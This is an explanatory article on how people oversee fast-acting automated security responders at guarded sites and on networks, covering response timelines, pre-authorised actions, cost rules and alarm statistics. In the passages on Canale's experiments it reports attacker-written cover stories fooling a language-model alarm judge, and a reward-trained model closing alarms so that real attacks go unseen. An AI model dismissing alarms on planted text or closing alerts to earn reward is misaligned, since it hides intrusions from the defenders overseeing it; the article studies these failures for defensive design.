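# Human Oversight of Fast-Acting Automated Security Systems During a Live Intrusion

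## How automated security systems and people share the work of stopping an intruder

Security systems for buildings and computer networks use machines to watch for intruders and people to decide how to respond. When an automated monitor, such as a fence sensor or a program that reads network records, detects a possible intrusion, it sends an alarm to an operator, the person at the console in an alarm station or network security operations centre. At a physical site, the operator can send a guard to look and intervene. Older systems only raised the alarm, but many now also include an automated responder, which acts against a suspected intruder by itself. It can lock a door, disable an account or disconnect a computer from the network, often within seconds and before anyone has looked at the alarm.

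People who oversee automated security systems decide in advance what the systems may do alone, judge their alarms, step in when they go wrong and answer for the result. Building security and network security use different terms and mostly different staff, but operators in both have much the same problem. They must work out from a few signals whether someone has broken in, while any intruder is still moving.

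### At a guarded site

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, has published one of the most detailed public descriptions of a guarded site, the *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021). The handbook covers nuclear plants and stores of nuclear material, which justify more fences and guards than a museum or a warehouse could afford, but the order of events during an intrusion is the same at any site.

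An alarm usually starts when a sensor trips and sends a signal to the alarm station, where the console shows the operator which sensor it was and a camera view of the spot. The operator then assesses the alarm by checking the camera images to see whether an intruder caused it. If the images aren't good enough, a guard goes to look and reports back. A large nuclear site may have several hundred cameras and sensors, all of which can produce alarms. The IAEA treats detection as complete only when assessment is complete, so a tripped sensor doesn't count as a detection until someone has established the cause.

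Once the operator judges the alarm to be real, the next decision is whom to send and what to tell them. The operator follows the intruder on camera and passes on the route, the person's appearance and any weapons. Meanwhile, containment stops the intruder from getting further. At most sites it relies on concrete and steel barriers that work without anyone activating them, but some barriers need a trigger. The IAEA mentions remote lockdown, including a temporary block on emergency exits, and systems that fill a space with smoke or foam. It says lockdown should follow an assessed alarm, with someone watching the area on camera, because staff may need that exit. It also says smoke must work reliably in an attack but not go off by accident during maintenance, when people may be in a confined space.

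During recovery, staff repair what the intruder broke, and guards take the place of a damaged fence until it is fixed. Investigators review the alarm logs and video, which they can match up only if all the systems use the same clock.

*Human Factors in Security* (Speed, Woo and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard design as one that automates detection, then hands over to a human operator for assessment and response. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, interviewed people who had done the operator's job and identified 10 sub-goals, 12 critical decisions and 63 pieces of information needed to make those decisions. One of the 12 is deciding whether an alarm is real, which the researchers found very complex in itself, although the operator has to do it quickly.

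### On a network

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a comparable reference for computer networks. It has three stages (detect, respond and recover), but the steps within them match those at the guarded site quite closely.

Monitoring software records events, which can be anything observable, such as a login, an update or a request to a server. There are far too many for people to read, so software filters them down to a set that a person can look at, and some of these become alarms. An operator then assesses the alarms. If the facts meet criteria the organisation wrote beforehand, someone declares an incident, which is the decision to start the full response. Containment follows, then removal of whatever the intruder left behind, then recovery. NIST notes that recovery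 now often takes weeks or months, whereas a decade or so ago it usually took a day or two.

More people share this work than in an alarm station. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) follows a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files for money, through four tiers of staff. The first tier watches and sorts the alarms. The second investigates and isolates the affected computers. The third, more senior tier looks for other places where the attacker has gained access, and the fourth handles policy, regulators and the largest decisions. NIST adds that an organisation's leaders may reserve high-impact actions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service. A small firm may have none of these tiers, only a contractor and somebody on call. Either way, the person who first sees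 the alarm often lacks the authority to act on it, and the person who has that authority may be asleep if the attack happens at night.

Automated systems do more of the work here than at a guarded site. NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security software carry out some containment alone, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It also suggests they consider whether to authorise outside companies, such as their internet provider, to act automatically against some attacks. It firmly recommends that staff still be able to choose and carry out containment by hand, either instead of the automatic measures or in addition to them.

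Some organisations delay containment and steer the attacker into a sealed-off decoy environment, where they can watch, usually to gather more evidence. NIST calls the delay potentially dangerous because the attacker may use the time to reach other systems, and it tells the response team to talk to its lawyers first.

The two chains also meet, since some computer intrusions begin with a physical break-in. NIST advises network defenders to monitor failed attempts to open doors and signs of tampering, among other things.

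### Three arrangements of human authority

When a security system can act as well as monitor, someone has to decide what part people play in its actions. The usual terms for this come from the debate over military robots. In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes: those that use force only on a human command, those that act while a person watches and can override them, and those that act without human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article about artificial intelligence in the US Department of Defense, defines the terms more generally. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human "off" or "out of" the loop is absent from it. DiNapoli grants that the "loop" wording has appeal but considers it a simplification.

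In security work the arrangements look like this.

**The person approves each action.** At some sites, the entry system shows the operator a stored photograph of whoever is at the door next to the live camera image, and the last lock opens only if the operator releases it. On a network, the software proposes isolating a server and does so only if a person approves.

**A person watches the software and can stop it.** The software removes a fraudulent email from every mailbox or isolates an infected laptop on its own. The operator can also reverse these actions.

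**The person sets the rules and reviews afterwards.** The system blocks a known hostile address or revokes a user's access, and somebody reads the log later. This arrangement is called "out of the loop", which is slightly misleading because a person decided in advance how the system should handle that type of case.

A single product can use two of these arrangements at once. Mohsin and colleagues describe response software that isolates ordinary machines by itself when it finds malicious code, but waits for an operator to confirm before it acts on a critical server or a privileged account. The arrangement therefore depends on the action and the target, so an organisation may not have just one.

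Mohsin and colleagues also try to put the choice into a formula. They score the machine's autonomy *A* from 0 to 1:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the operators' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. The human share is the remainder, *H* = 1 − *A*. The formula sensibly gives people more authority when tasks are complex or risky, and gives the system more as it earns trust. But when trust reaches 1, the second term vanishes and the system gets full autonomy however risky the action is. Few managers would accept that for the shutdown of a hospital's servers. The formula also has no term for time, so two intrusions of equal complexity and risk get the same arrangement even if one will be over before the operator has read the alarm.

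### The race against the intruder

At a guarded site, the defenders have to assess the alarm, send guards and get them there before the intruder can get through the remaining barriers and finish the attack. According to the IAEA, only delay after first detection helps the response. A thick outer wall with no sensor on it slows the intruder but doesn't help the guards, because they aren't on their way yet.

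At a hypothetical site, the barriers delay an intruder for 240 seconds after the sensor trips. Assessing the alarm takes 60 seconds, dispatching the guards takes 30, and their travel takes 180, for a total of 270 seconds. The guards arrive 30 seconds after the intruder has finished, even though every part of the system worked.

Automation can change this result in several places, and the table shows what each change does to the margin.

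| Change | Response time | Barrier time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 s | 240 s | 30 s late |
| Camera images from just before the alarm appear with it, so assessment takes 20 s | 230 s | 240 s | 10 s to spare |
| The system sends the guards at once, without assessment | 180 s | 240 s | 60 s to spare |
| Doors on the route lock by themselves and hold the intruder for another 60 s | 270 s | 300 s | 30 s to spare |

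None of the measures in the table shortens the 180 seconds guards need to cross the site. Software can reduce the time spent looking, deciding and telling the guards, and it can delay the intruder by closing doors. Removing human judgement altogether gives the biggest gain, but guards then run to every alarm, including the false ones. The automatic doors also lock in front of staff as readily as in front of an intruder.

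Planners use the same arithmetic to decide which sensors are worth having. They look for the critical detection point, the last place on the intruder's route where detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, teaches trainees to find this point by working backwards from the intruder's escape. In one exercise, trainees start with the 10 seconds the intruder needs to get out over the fence, add the 30 seconds needed to reach it, and continue back along the route, comparing the running total with the response time of 100 seconds. Sensors beyond the critical point may help with an arrest but will not prevent the theft.

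The IAEA turns this into a probability. The chance of interrupting the intruder, *P*ᵢ, is the chance that at least one of the timely sensors works:

*P*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…

where *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the timely sensors only. Suppose the invented site also has a fence sensor, which the intruder passes a minute before reaching the inner one, and that the fence sensor catches 80% of intruders and the inner one 90%. With a response time of 270 seconds the fence sensor is timely (300 seconds remain) and the inner one is not (240 remain), so *P*ᵢ is 0.8. Cut assessment to 20 seconds and both count: *P*ᵢ rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.98. The site has bought no new equipment. A slow assessment had made its better sensor useless.

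These calculations simplify real conditions. The formula treats the sensors' failures as independent, but an intruder with inside knowledge may know how to beat both. Guards who arrive in time must still defeat the intruder, so the IAEA multiplies *P*ᵢ by the probability that they do. The times also vary from shift to shift, so the handbook suggests measuring them in exercises, for example one for each shift of responders.

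Sixty seconds may be too little time for assessment in a real attack, which can set off several sensors in a row. Speed and colleagues watched the developer of an alarm console try to follow the site's standard procedure, which required acknowledging every alarm through a series of menus and check boxes. When alarms came in quick succession, the procedure rapidly overwhelmed the developer. This was only one informal observation, but it casts doubt on using a single fixed assessment time.

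### The same race on a network

Breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the move to the next machine, is the network equivalent of barrier time. Before that move, defenders need to isolate only one computer, but afterwards they must first find out how many are affected. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest was 27 seconds. The average pace was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. In one case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

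CrowdStrike sells protection against this, and its figures come from intrusions it observed itself, so they need a second source. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) is the closest match. It uses the same measure on that company's own cases and reports an average of 34 minutes in 2025 and a fastest time of 4 minutes. Both companies' averages are roughly half an hour, which makes the average believable. Their fastest times differ by a factor of nearly nine, but such a difference is to be expected when each figure rests on a single case. ReliaQuest's data is independent of CrowdStrike's, but ReliaQuest is also a vendor and has similar motives. Both averages also leave out intruders who were stopped on the first machine, because they have no breakout time.

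Other firms measure other intervals. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026), a trade-press account of case data from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, and the report puts the median time to that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than 8 hours in 2022. The drop is due more to preparation than to anyone moving faster, since the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Either way, defenders may have no quiet period in which to deal with an alarm that looks minor.

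The same investigations found that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11, and the median espionage intrusion for 122. When an intruder stays hidden for four months, the failure is in detection, and responding seconds faster makes no difference.

The 240 seconds at the invented site started when the sensor tripped, but the 29 minutes start at the break-in, whether or not anything has detected it. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm 5 minutes after first access, the alarm waits 8 minutes for a free operator, assessment takes 10, and reaching the on-call manager who may authorise isolation takes another 10. That totals 33 minutes, and an intruder of average speed would have moved on to another machine 4 minutes earlier. If the operator may isolate the machine without calling anyone, the total drops to 23 minutes, which leaves 6 to spare.

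Distance also adds almost no delay on a network, because a command to isolate a computer takes effect almost at once wherever the computer is. Nearly all of the delay after the alarm comes from people waiting, reading and asking permission, so automation could help much more here than in a building. ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026) reports that organisations can contain a threat within 4 minutes with automation, against up to 16 hours by hand. ReliaQuest sells this automation, and its comparison sets a good result for automation against the worst result for people. Even if the 4-minute figure is accurate, it only matches the fastest intruder in ReliaQuest's own cases and is much slower than CrowdStrike's 27 seconds. An automated system also cannot respond until the monitor detects the intruder. In the example above, the first signal comes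 after 5 minutes, so even instant isolation would have come far too late to stop the 27-second intruder.

At that speed, the three arrangements become harder to tell apart. A person who must approve each action becomes the slowest part of the defence, and a person who watches with a power of veto cannot use it in time. Human Rights Watch has argued similarly that a weapon under very limited supervision is effectively out of the loop, whatever its designers call it. People then exercise their judgement only in advance, by setting limits on what the machine may do.

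Operators learn more about an alarm by waiting. The experts whom Speed and colleagues interviewed asked for the location and type of every sensor in alarm, and the researchers concluded that they were trying to find out whether the alarms traced a path from the perimeter towards the thing worth protecting. Wind and rain set sensors off at random and animals wander, but an intruder heads for a target. It takes several alarms to reveal a path, and the intruder has already covered the ground that they mark. An operator can see the path of a slow intruder in time to act, but a fast intruder sets off a single alarm and leaves no time. Automatic locking or isolation does the most good against a fast intruder, but at that point nobody can yet tell whether it has caught an intruder or a colleague.

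## Deciding in advance what the system may do without asking

If an organisation lets an automated responder act before anyone has checked the alarm, it has to decide beforehand which mistakes it can accept. It lists pre-authorised actions, which an accountable person allows the responder to take without asking, within stated limits. The responder must wait for an operator's decision before taking any other action.

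Each entry should name both an action and its target, since few organisations would let the system isolate the payroll server as readily as a sales assistant's laptop.

### What makes an action safe to hand over

Most schemes start with reversibility, and they disagree about it more than one might expect. Isolation, for example, cuts a computer off from the network until somebody reconnects it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about how far AI models should run software security by themselves, would let a machine isolate a production computer alone if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, describe a response system that treats disconnecting a computer as irreversible, so a person has to approve it. The same system quarantines a mailbox without asking, once a second program has checked the reasoning.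 (They are not quite consistent here, since they also write that no change to infrastructure goes ahead without a person's click.)

Isolating a computer can reasonably be called reversible or irreversible. An operator can restore the connection with one command, but can't recover the work lost in the meantime. For a laptop that might be ten minutes of email, and for a server that takes card payments it is ten minutes of sales. Staff need to be able to undo the action quickly compared with how fast the damage grows. In an outline for SANS, a security training organisation, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser recommends letting the system act alone only when they can. Sometimes an organisation can make an action reversible. For example, software that removes fraudulent emails can quarantine them instead of deleting them, so that an administrator can restore a legitimate message.

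The number of people or machines an action affects matters partly because larger mistakes take longer to reverse. If the responder wrongly isolates one laptop, the help desk can reconnect it and apologize. But if a monitor mistakes a software update for an attack, the responder may isolate every laptop that installed it before the first complaint arrives. If four help desk workers each need five minutes per laptop, reconnecting 400 laptops takes them more than eight hours. A simple precaution is to require the responder to ask a person after isolating, say, three machines. This cap limits even the errors that nobody thought of, but it also stops containment when an intruder really has taken over 50 machines, so the system should alert a person immediately when it reaches the cap. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system adds another check by first trying each containment measure on a model of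 the network, to catch blunders such as quarantining the only server that translates names into network addresses.

The strength of evidence is hard to judge because the confidence figure attached to an alarm is often not a probability. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had language models judge alarms in a simulated company network and compared their stated confidence with the truth. The comparison used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Two commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18, while answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. Several smaller models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a rule to act at 90% confidence would not have blocked any of their actions. A better guide is how many of the last hundred alarms of the same type turned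 out to be real.

Intruders also write some of the evidence, such as the names of their programs and the reasons they give when requesting emergency access. Canale had an attacking model invent such texts and retry after seeing only the verdict. Within eight attempts, the texts led the weaker commercial model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had not dismissed without them. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that the maintenance team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair.

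A second monitor that agrees with the first strengthens the evidence only if the two make different mistakes. Ghanem proposes a way to measure this for programs that write code and programs that check it, which also applies to monitors. Testers divide the rate at which the checker misses the first program's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from other sources. If those rates are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, and the checker is poorly suited to checking that program.

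The last criterion is the harm done while waiting for approval, which depends on what the intruder is doing and how long a review takes. Published response times can leave out the review. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that supposedly ends with human approval, but their breakdown stops when the recommendation appears on the operator's screen, so it excludes the time the operator needs to read the explanation and decide. Generating that explanation with a language model takes up 60% of the 6.3 seconds.

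### Moving the human decision upstream

Ghanem expects staff to drop any approval rule that slows down urgent containment, such as quarantining a computer that is sending data out, and would therefore move the human decision "upstream", so that people decide in advance what the machine may do. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a set of actions that the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time, with limits on each. Only people may change this envelope. The machine acts at full speed within it, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The machine must wait for approval before taking any other action, and may not take one that can't wait.

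Ghanem's detailed conditions are looser than this description. They allow an action too urgent for review if it is reversible *or* if an independent check can verify that it is right. Taken literally, they would let a machine wipe a disk if the evidence were good enough. An organisation that adopts the scheme would do better to require reversibility every time.

A harder problem is noticing a case that the rules did not foresee. If the case calls for an action that was not approved in advance, the responder has to ask, and an operator sees it. But sometimes an action follows the rules and is still wrong. Suppose a hospital lets its responder isolate staff laptops, and it isolates a nurse's laptop that is running a display in an operating theatre. The log entry looks like all the others. Ghanem gives a supervisor a live veto, but it would come too late. If auditors read a tenth of the log,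 there is a 90% chance that they miss the entry. The nurse notices at once. In practice, the person affected is often the quickest to spot an unforeseen case, but this helps only if they have a number to call and somebody there can reverse the action.

When the rules omit a case, Ghanem gives the decision to the person who owns them. The owner may rewrite the rules for the next incident, but is unlikely to be at the console during the current one.

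Some intrusions that the rules do not cover raise no alarm. Canale's recommended detection system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules had been tuned for (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types (17%). The limits on the responder made no difference for the 67 missed attacks of other types, because nothing triggered the responder.

Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of automatic actions taken within set limits catches more errors than having a person approve each action. If true, this would be the best support for deciding in advance what the system may do without asking, but Ghanem reports no new experiment. The hypothesis is plausible because people who approve hundreds of mostly correct proposals tend to stop reading them. Ghanem would consider it refuted if approvers kept catching errors at the same rate as the volume rose.

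### Writing the authority down

Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) is a table for recording these decisions, with one row for each security task in which a machine's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse. It sorts what the machine does into five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Each class gets its own level of autonomy:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the machine recommends and a person acts.
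- Supervised: the machine acts once a person has approved.
- Conditional: the machine acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the machine acts alone and a person audits afterwards.

According to Zeltser, the biggest jump in authority is from Supervised to Conditional, because the machine then no longer needs approval for each action.

Here is one row, set out vertically, for an invented company that wants to contain infected laptops quickly.

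| Decision | Entry for "isolate staff laptops" |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Isolate laptops (Write): Conditional, at most three an hour, and only if two separate monitors have raised an alarm on the same laptop. Message the laptop's user (Send): Advisory. Delete files: Supervised. |
| Accountable person | Head of security operations |
| Gate | The operator on shift approves a fourth laptop or any server, and can reconnect any machine. |
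| Remaining risk and safeguard | A salesperson may lose the network during a client call. The help desk answers within two minutes and can reconnect the laptop. |
| What reopens the decision | Three wrongful isolations in a quarter, or a new version of the model. The row expires on 30 June 2027. |

The row has an expiry date because people forget what they have allowed. If nobody renews it, isolation drops back to Supervised and an operator has to approve each isolation. That nuisance prompts the head of security operations to look at the record and decide again. A new version of the model also reopens the row, because the responder's authority was based on how the old version performed.

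Assigning actions to these classes takes some care. Isolating a laptop counts as a Write because the system can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program counts as a Delete because it destroys whatever the program held in memory, which may be the only evidence of what the intruder did.

The matrix records a decision but does not supply the numbers behind it. In the example, both "three an hour" and the choice to hold back servers are guesses.

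### The act-or-ask rule

A short calculation can replace some of the guessing. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm comes from a real intrusion, *c* the cost of a wrongful action, *h* the harm an intruder does per minute and *t* the minutes a review takes. If the responder acts at once, it makes a mistake only when there is no intruder, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it asks first, a real intruder gets *t* more minutes, at an expected cost of *p* × *h* × *t*. The responder should act at once if

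(1 − *p*)*c* < *p* × *h* × *t*

Suppose that *p* is 0.9, *h* is 100 and *t* is 20, with costs in any currency.

| Target | Cost of a wrongful isolation | Expected cost of acting at once | Expected cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 2,000 | 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 | 0.9 × 100 × 20 = 1,800 | Isolate at once |
| Payment server | 50,000 | 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000 | 0.9 × 100 × 20 = 1,800 | Refer to a person |

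Under the same rule, the evidence is strong enough for the system to act at once when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *ht*). This threshold is 50% for the laptop and about 96% for the payment server.

The result for the server depends on the assumed harm rate and review time. The example uses the same harm per minute for both machines, although an intruder on a payment server can probably do more damage. If the harm exceeds about 278 a minute, the responder should isolate the server at once too. A review time of twenty minutes may be right when an operator is on shift, but if a review takes more than 56 minutes at night, acting at once becomes less harmful than waiting. The list of pre-authorised actions could therefore reasonably allow the responder to isolate the server without asking at night but not during the day, even for the same alarm.

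The rule optimistically assumes that review catches every mistake. Suppose instead that operators approve one in five wrongful isolations and dismiss one in 20 real intrusions, and that each dismissed intrusion costs another 100,000. Asking about the payment server then prevents only four-fifths of the wrongful isolations, which is worth 4,000 instead of 5,000. It also costs 0.9 × (2,000 + 0.05 × 100,000), or 6,300, instead of 1,800. Asking now costs more than it saves, so the responder should isolate the server at once. Poor review strengthens the case for automation, although a manager might prefer to pay for better review.

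The rule also leaves out anything between full isolation and doing nothing. Suppose the responder could block the server's new outgoing connections while it waits for the operator. If blocking them wrongly would cost 5,000 and blocking them during a real intrusion would halve the harm per minute, the expected cost is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 50 × 20, or 1,400. That is lower than the expected cost of only asking (1,800) or isolating at once (5,000).

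Real harm also comes in jumps rather than at a steady rate per minute, for example when the intruder reaches a second machine. The figures for *c* and *h* are estimates at best, so the rule is more useful for finding which estimate would change the decision than for deciding close cases.

### What happened when a simulated responder acted alone

Canale also compared human review with automatic containment. The simulated company has 200 people and 343 devices and is modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The experiment used a two-day run that mixed 73 attacks with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real fault. A language model judged each alarm, and Canale used its verdicts to simulate the response under three policies.

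Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alarm after a delay drawn from a working-hours pattern. Under the second, the responder immediately isolated the suspect account or machine if the model classified the alarm as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alarms the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a person. The third policy raised the threshold to 0.95, and Canale gives only the number of actions and errors for it.

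| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Of which wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alarm | 32 | 28.7 min | 76 | – | – |
| Automatic at 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 min | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic at 0.95 | – | – | – | 14 | 1.3 |

The automatic policy was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks. The model could close alarms as well as carry out isolation, and the closed alarms, not the speed, caused the shortfall. When the model classified a real attack as benign, the alarm disappeared and no person saw it. Only 39 of the 73 attacks had raised an alarm. When Canale tested two commercial models on these alarms, one left 17 of the 39 attacks with no open alarm and the other left 12. The difference of 15 contained attacks between the two policies is consistent with that range.

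The act-or-ask rule would not have caught this because it covers only the decision to isolate. Closing an alarm is also an action and needs its own entry on the list. A responder that isolated at once on a malicious verdict but sent everything else to a person would probably have stayed fast and still caught most of the 32 attacks, but people would still have had to do many of the 76 daily reviews.

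The two medians also describe different attacks. The 8.9-minute median covers the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained, which may have been the easier ones, so the figures don't show that automation saves 20 minutes on any given attack. Canale specifies a delay for the simulated reviewer but no error rate, which favors human review in the comparison.

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 prevented 0.7 wrongful actions a day, but also about 1.3 correct ones. With the laptop figures above, the stricter setting saves 1,400 a day in wrongful isolations and loses 2,600 through delay, so it isn't worthwhile. For payment servers it is, because it saves 35,000 and loses the same 2,600. The right threshold therefore depends on the target, and a single company-wide setting will be wrong for some systems.

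The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day on 200 people, far more than a real company would see. In it, 14 of the 16 automatic actions were correct, which makes *p* about 0.88. If attacks were ten times rarer and the harmless look-alikes stayed the same, there would be 1.4 correct actions a day and still 2 wrongful ones. *p* would then be about 0.41, which is too low even for isolating laptops immediately.

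Canale's remedy was to limit which alarms the model could close. In the recommended system, severe signals and alarms with a high risk score go straight to a person, and the model may close the rest only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Over three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached a person whatever the model decided. Google's Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and helped cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. On three new runs, it lost four attacks. These runs measured what reached people, not how fast anyone contained the attacks.

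A system can also acquire a threshold for closing alarms that nobody chose. Canale trained a small model that scored 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for referring it. For a real attack, it scored −1 for closing the alarm and 0.5 for referring it. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, closing it scores 1 − 2*p* on average and referring it scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model that learned this perfectly would close an alarm with a 39% chance of being real, which no security manager would knowingly approve. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of the alarms from unfamiliar types of attack, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not prove it, and a heavier penalty for closing real attacks gave mixed results.

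### What official guidance settles

Organisations sometimes cite draft official texts as if they were standards. NIST's incident response recommendations are final and date from April 2025. They suggest considering automatic containment and keeping a manual alternative, but leave each organisation to choose which actions to automate.

NIST's newer text on AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers both the security of AI systems and the use of AI for defence, but it is still a draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft", a stage before the initial public draft. NIST's *Topics for Community Discussion* (2026), written for a meeting that April, mentions more than 1,400 comments and a next draft in preparation. By then, NIST preferred to drop the preliminary draft's ranking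 of recommendations by priority because priorities vary too much between sectors. A company that built its plans on that ranking may have to redo them.

The third text is joint guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026 as released guidance, not a draft for comment. Agentic AI systems carry out tasks by themselves, so the term covers an automated responder built on a language model. The agencies recommend introducing such systems in stages, beginning with lower-risk tasks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. This fits Zeltser's approach, in which a machine starts under supervision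 and is given more authority based on its record. The recommendation would also favour starting with laptops rather than payment servers.

### Doors with people behind them

Ghanem limits the argument to software and says that physical systems would need separate treatment, because their actions often can't be reversed. Even locking a door can do irreversible harm. An operator can unlock it in a second, but if there is a fire, or an armed intruder is on the same side of the door, unlocking it later doesn't undo what happened to the people inside. A wrongful action therefore carries a small chance of a death, and an organisation should not weigh that chance against stolen goods in the act-or-ask rule. It is better to set a fixed limit first, such as allowing the responder to lock a door against entry only if it still opens from the inside. The organisation can then apply the rule to the remaining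 actions.

The harm from waiting also works differently in a building. At the invented site in the previous section, waiting does no harm unless it makes the guards arrive too late, in which case the whole defence fails. Assessment there takes 60 seconds, and an automatic door holds the intruder for another 60. If the intruder reaches the door 90 seconds after the sensor trips, the operator has time to assess the alarm, lock the door and gain the full delay. A door only 20 seconds from the sensor has to lock automatically, because the intruder would be through it before the assessment ended. The site therefore needs to pre-authorise locking only for the doors nearest its sensors, and the operator can decide on the rest. Most of the site can then still follow the IAEA's advice that lockdown should follow an assessed alarm.

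Some sites may still want a door that locks in both directions to trap a thief. The responder would then need to know that no staff are in the room, but a tripped motion sensor shows only that someone is there, not who it is.

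## Judging an alarm as it arrives

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 events, such as logins or movements at a fence, and 10 of them are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
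| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The operator gets about 209 alarms, and 9.5 of them come from real intrusions. The predictive value of an alarm, meaning the share of alarms that are real, is therefore only 4.5%. Someone who has read that the monitor is "95% accurate" may expect about 95% of its alarms to be real.

These proportions are realistic. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, which raised about 100 alarms a day while the university had two to four actual incidents. The predictive value was therefore at most 4%.

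Better detection hardly helps. If the monitor in the example caught all 10 intrusions, the predictive value would rise to 4.8%. Cutting the wrongly flagged share of harmless events from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 32%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless event in 1,000. (The term "false alarm rate" is a trap here. It can mean the 2% of harmless events that set off an alarm or the 95.5% of alarms that are false. The experiments below use the second meaning.)

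### Bayes' rule

The general formula behind the table is Bayes' rule. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, it is

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(alarm | intrusion) × P(intrusion) / P(alarm)

P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms, so it is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999, or 0.0209. The probability that an alarm is real is 0.00095 / 0.0209, which is 4.5% again.

The rule is easier to use at a console in its odds form:

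odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is with an intruder than without one. For this alarm it is 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. The odds of an intrusion start at 1 to 999 and become 47.5 to 999, or roughly 1 to 21, so the alarm is probably false even though it is quite informative.

This predictive value is also the *p* in the act-or-ask rule. Under that rule, *p* had to reach 50% before the responder could isolate a laptop at once, so an alarm at 4.5% falls far short. Reaching 50% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21.

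### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

People can depend on a monitor in two ways. Compliance is acting when it sounds, as when an operator checks the cameras after each alarm. Reliance is relaxing while it is silent, as when an operator does paperwork because no alarm has sounded. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer first suggested this distinction after an experiment and then developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

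In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are real, and reliance should depend on how often silence is justified. In the example, silence is justified 99.995% of the time. A sensible operator would therefore doubt almost every alarm and trust silence almost completely, even though the system misses one intrusion in 20.

False alarms mainly damage compliance, meaning that operators respond more slowly or stop responding (the "cry wolf" effect). Missed intrusions mainly damage reliance. An operator who learns that the monitor missed someone goes back to watching the screens, which takes attention from other work. Human-factors researchers use "disuse" for neglecting a useful monitor and "misuse" for depending on one too much. Disuse often begins when designers choose an alarm threshold without considering how rare intrusions are.

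People don't adjust to a monitor's quality as fully as this account suggests they should. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), students sorted items in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning light. For some students, the light carried no information. They improved with practice but kept responding to the light until the end.

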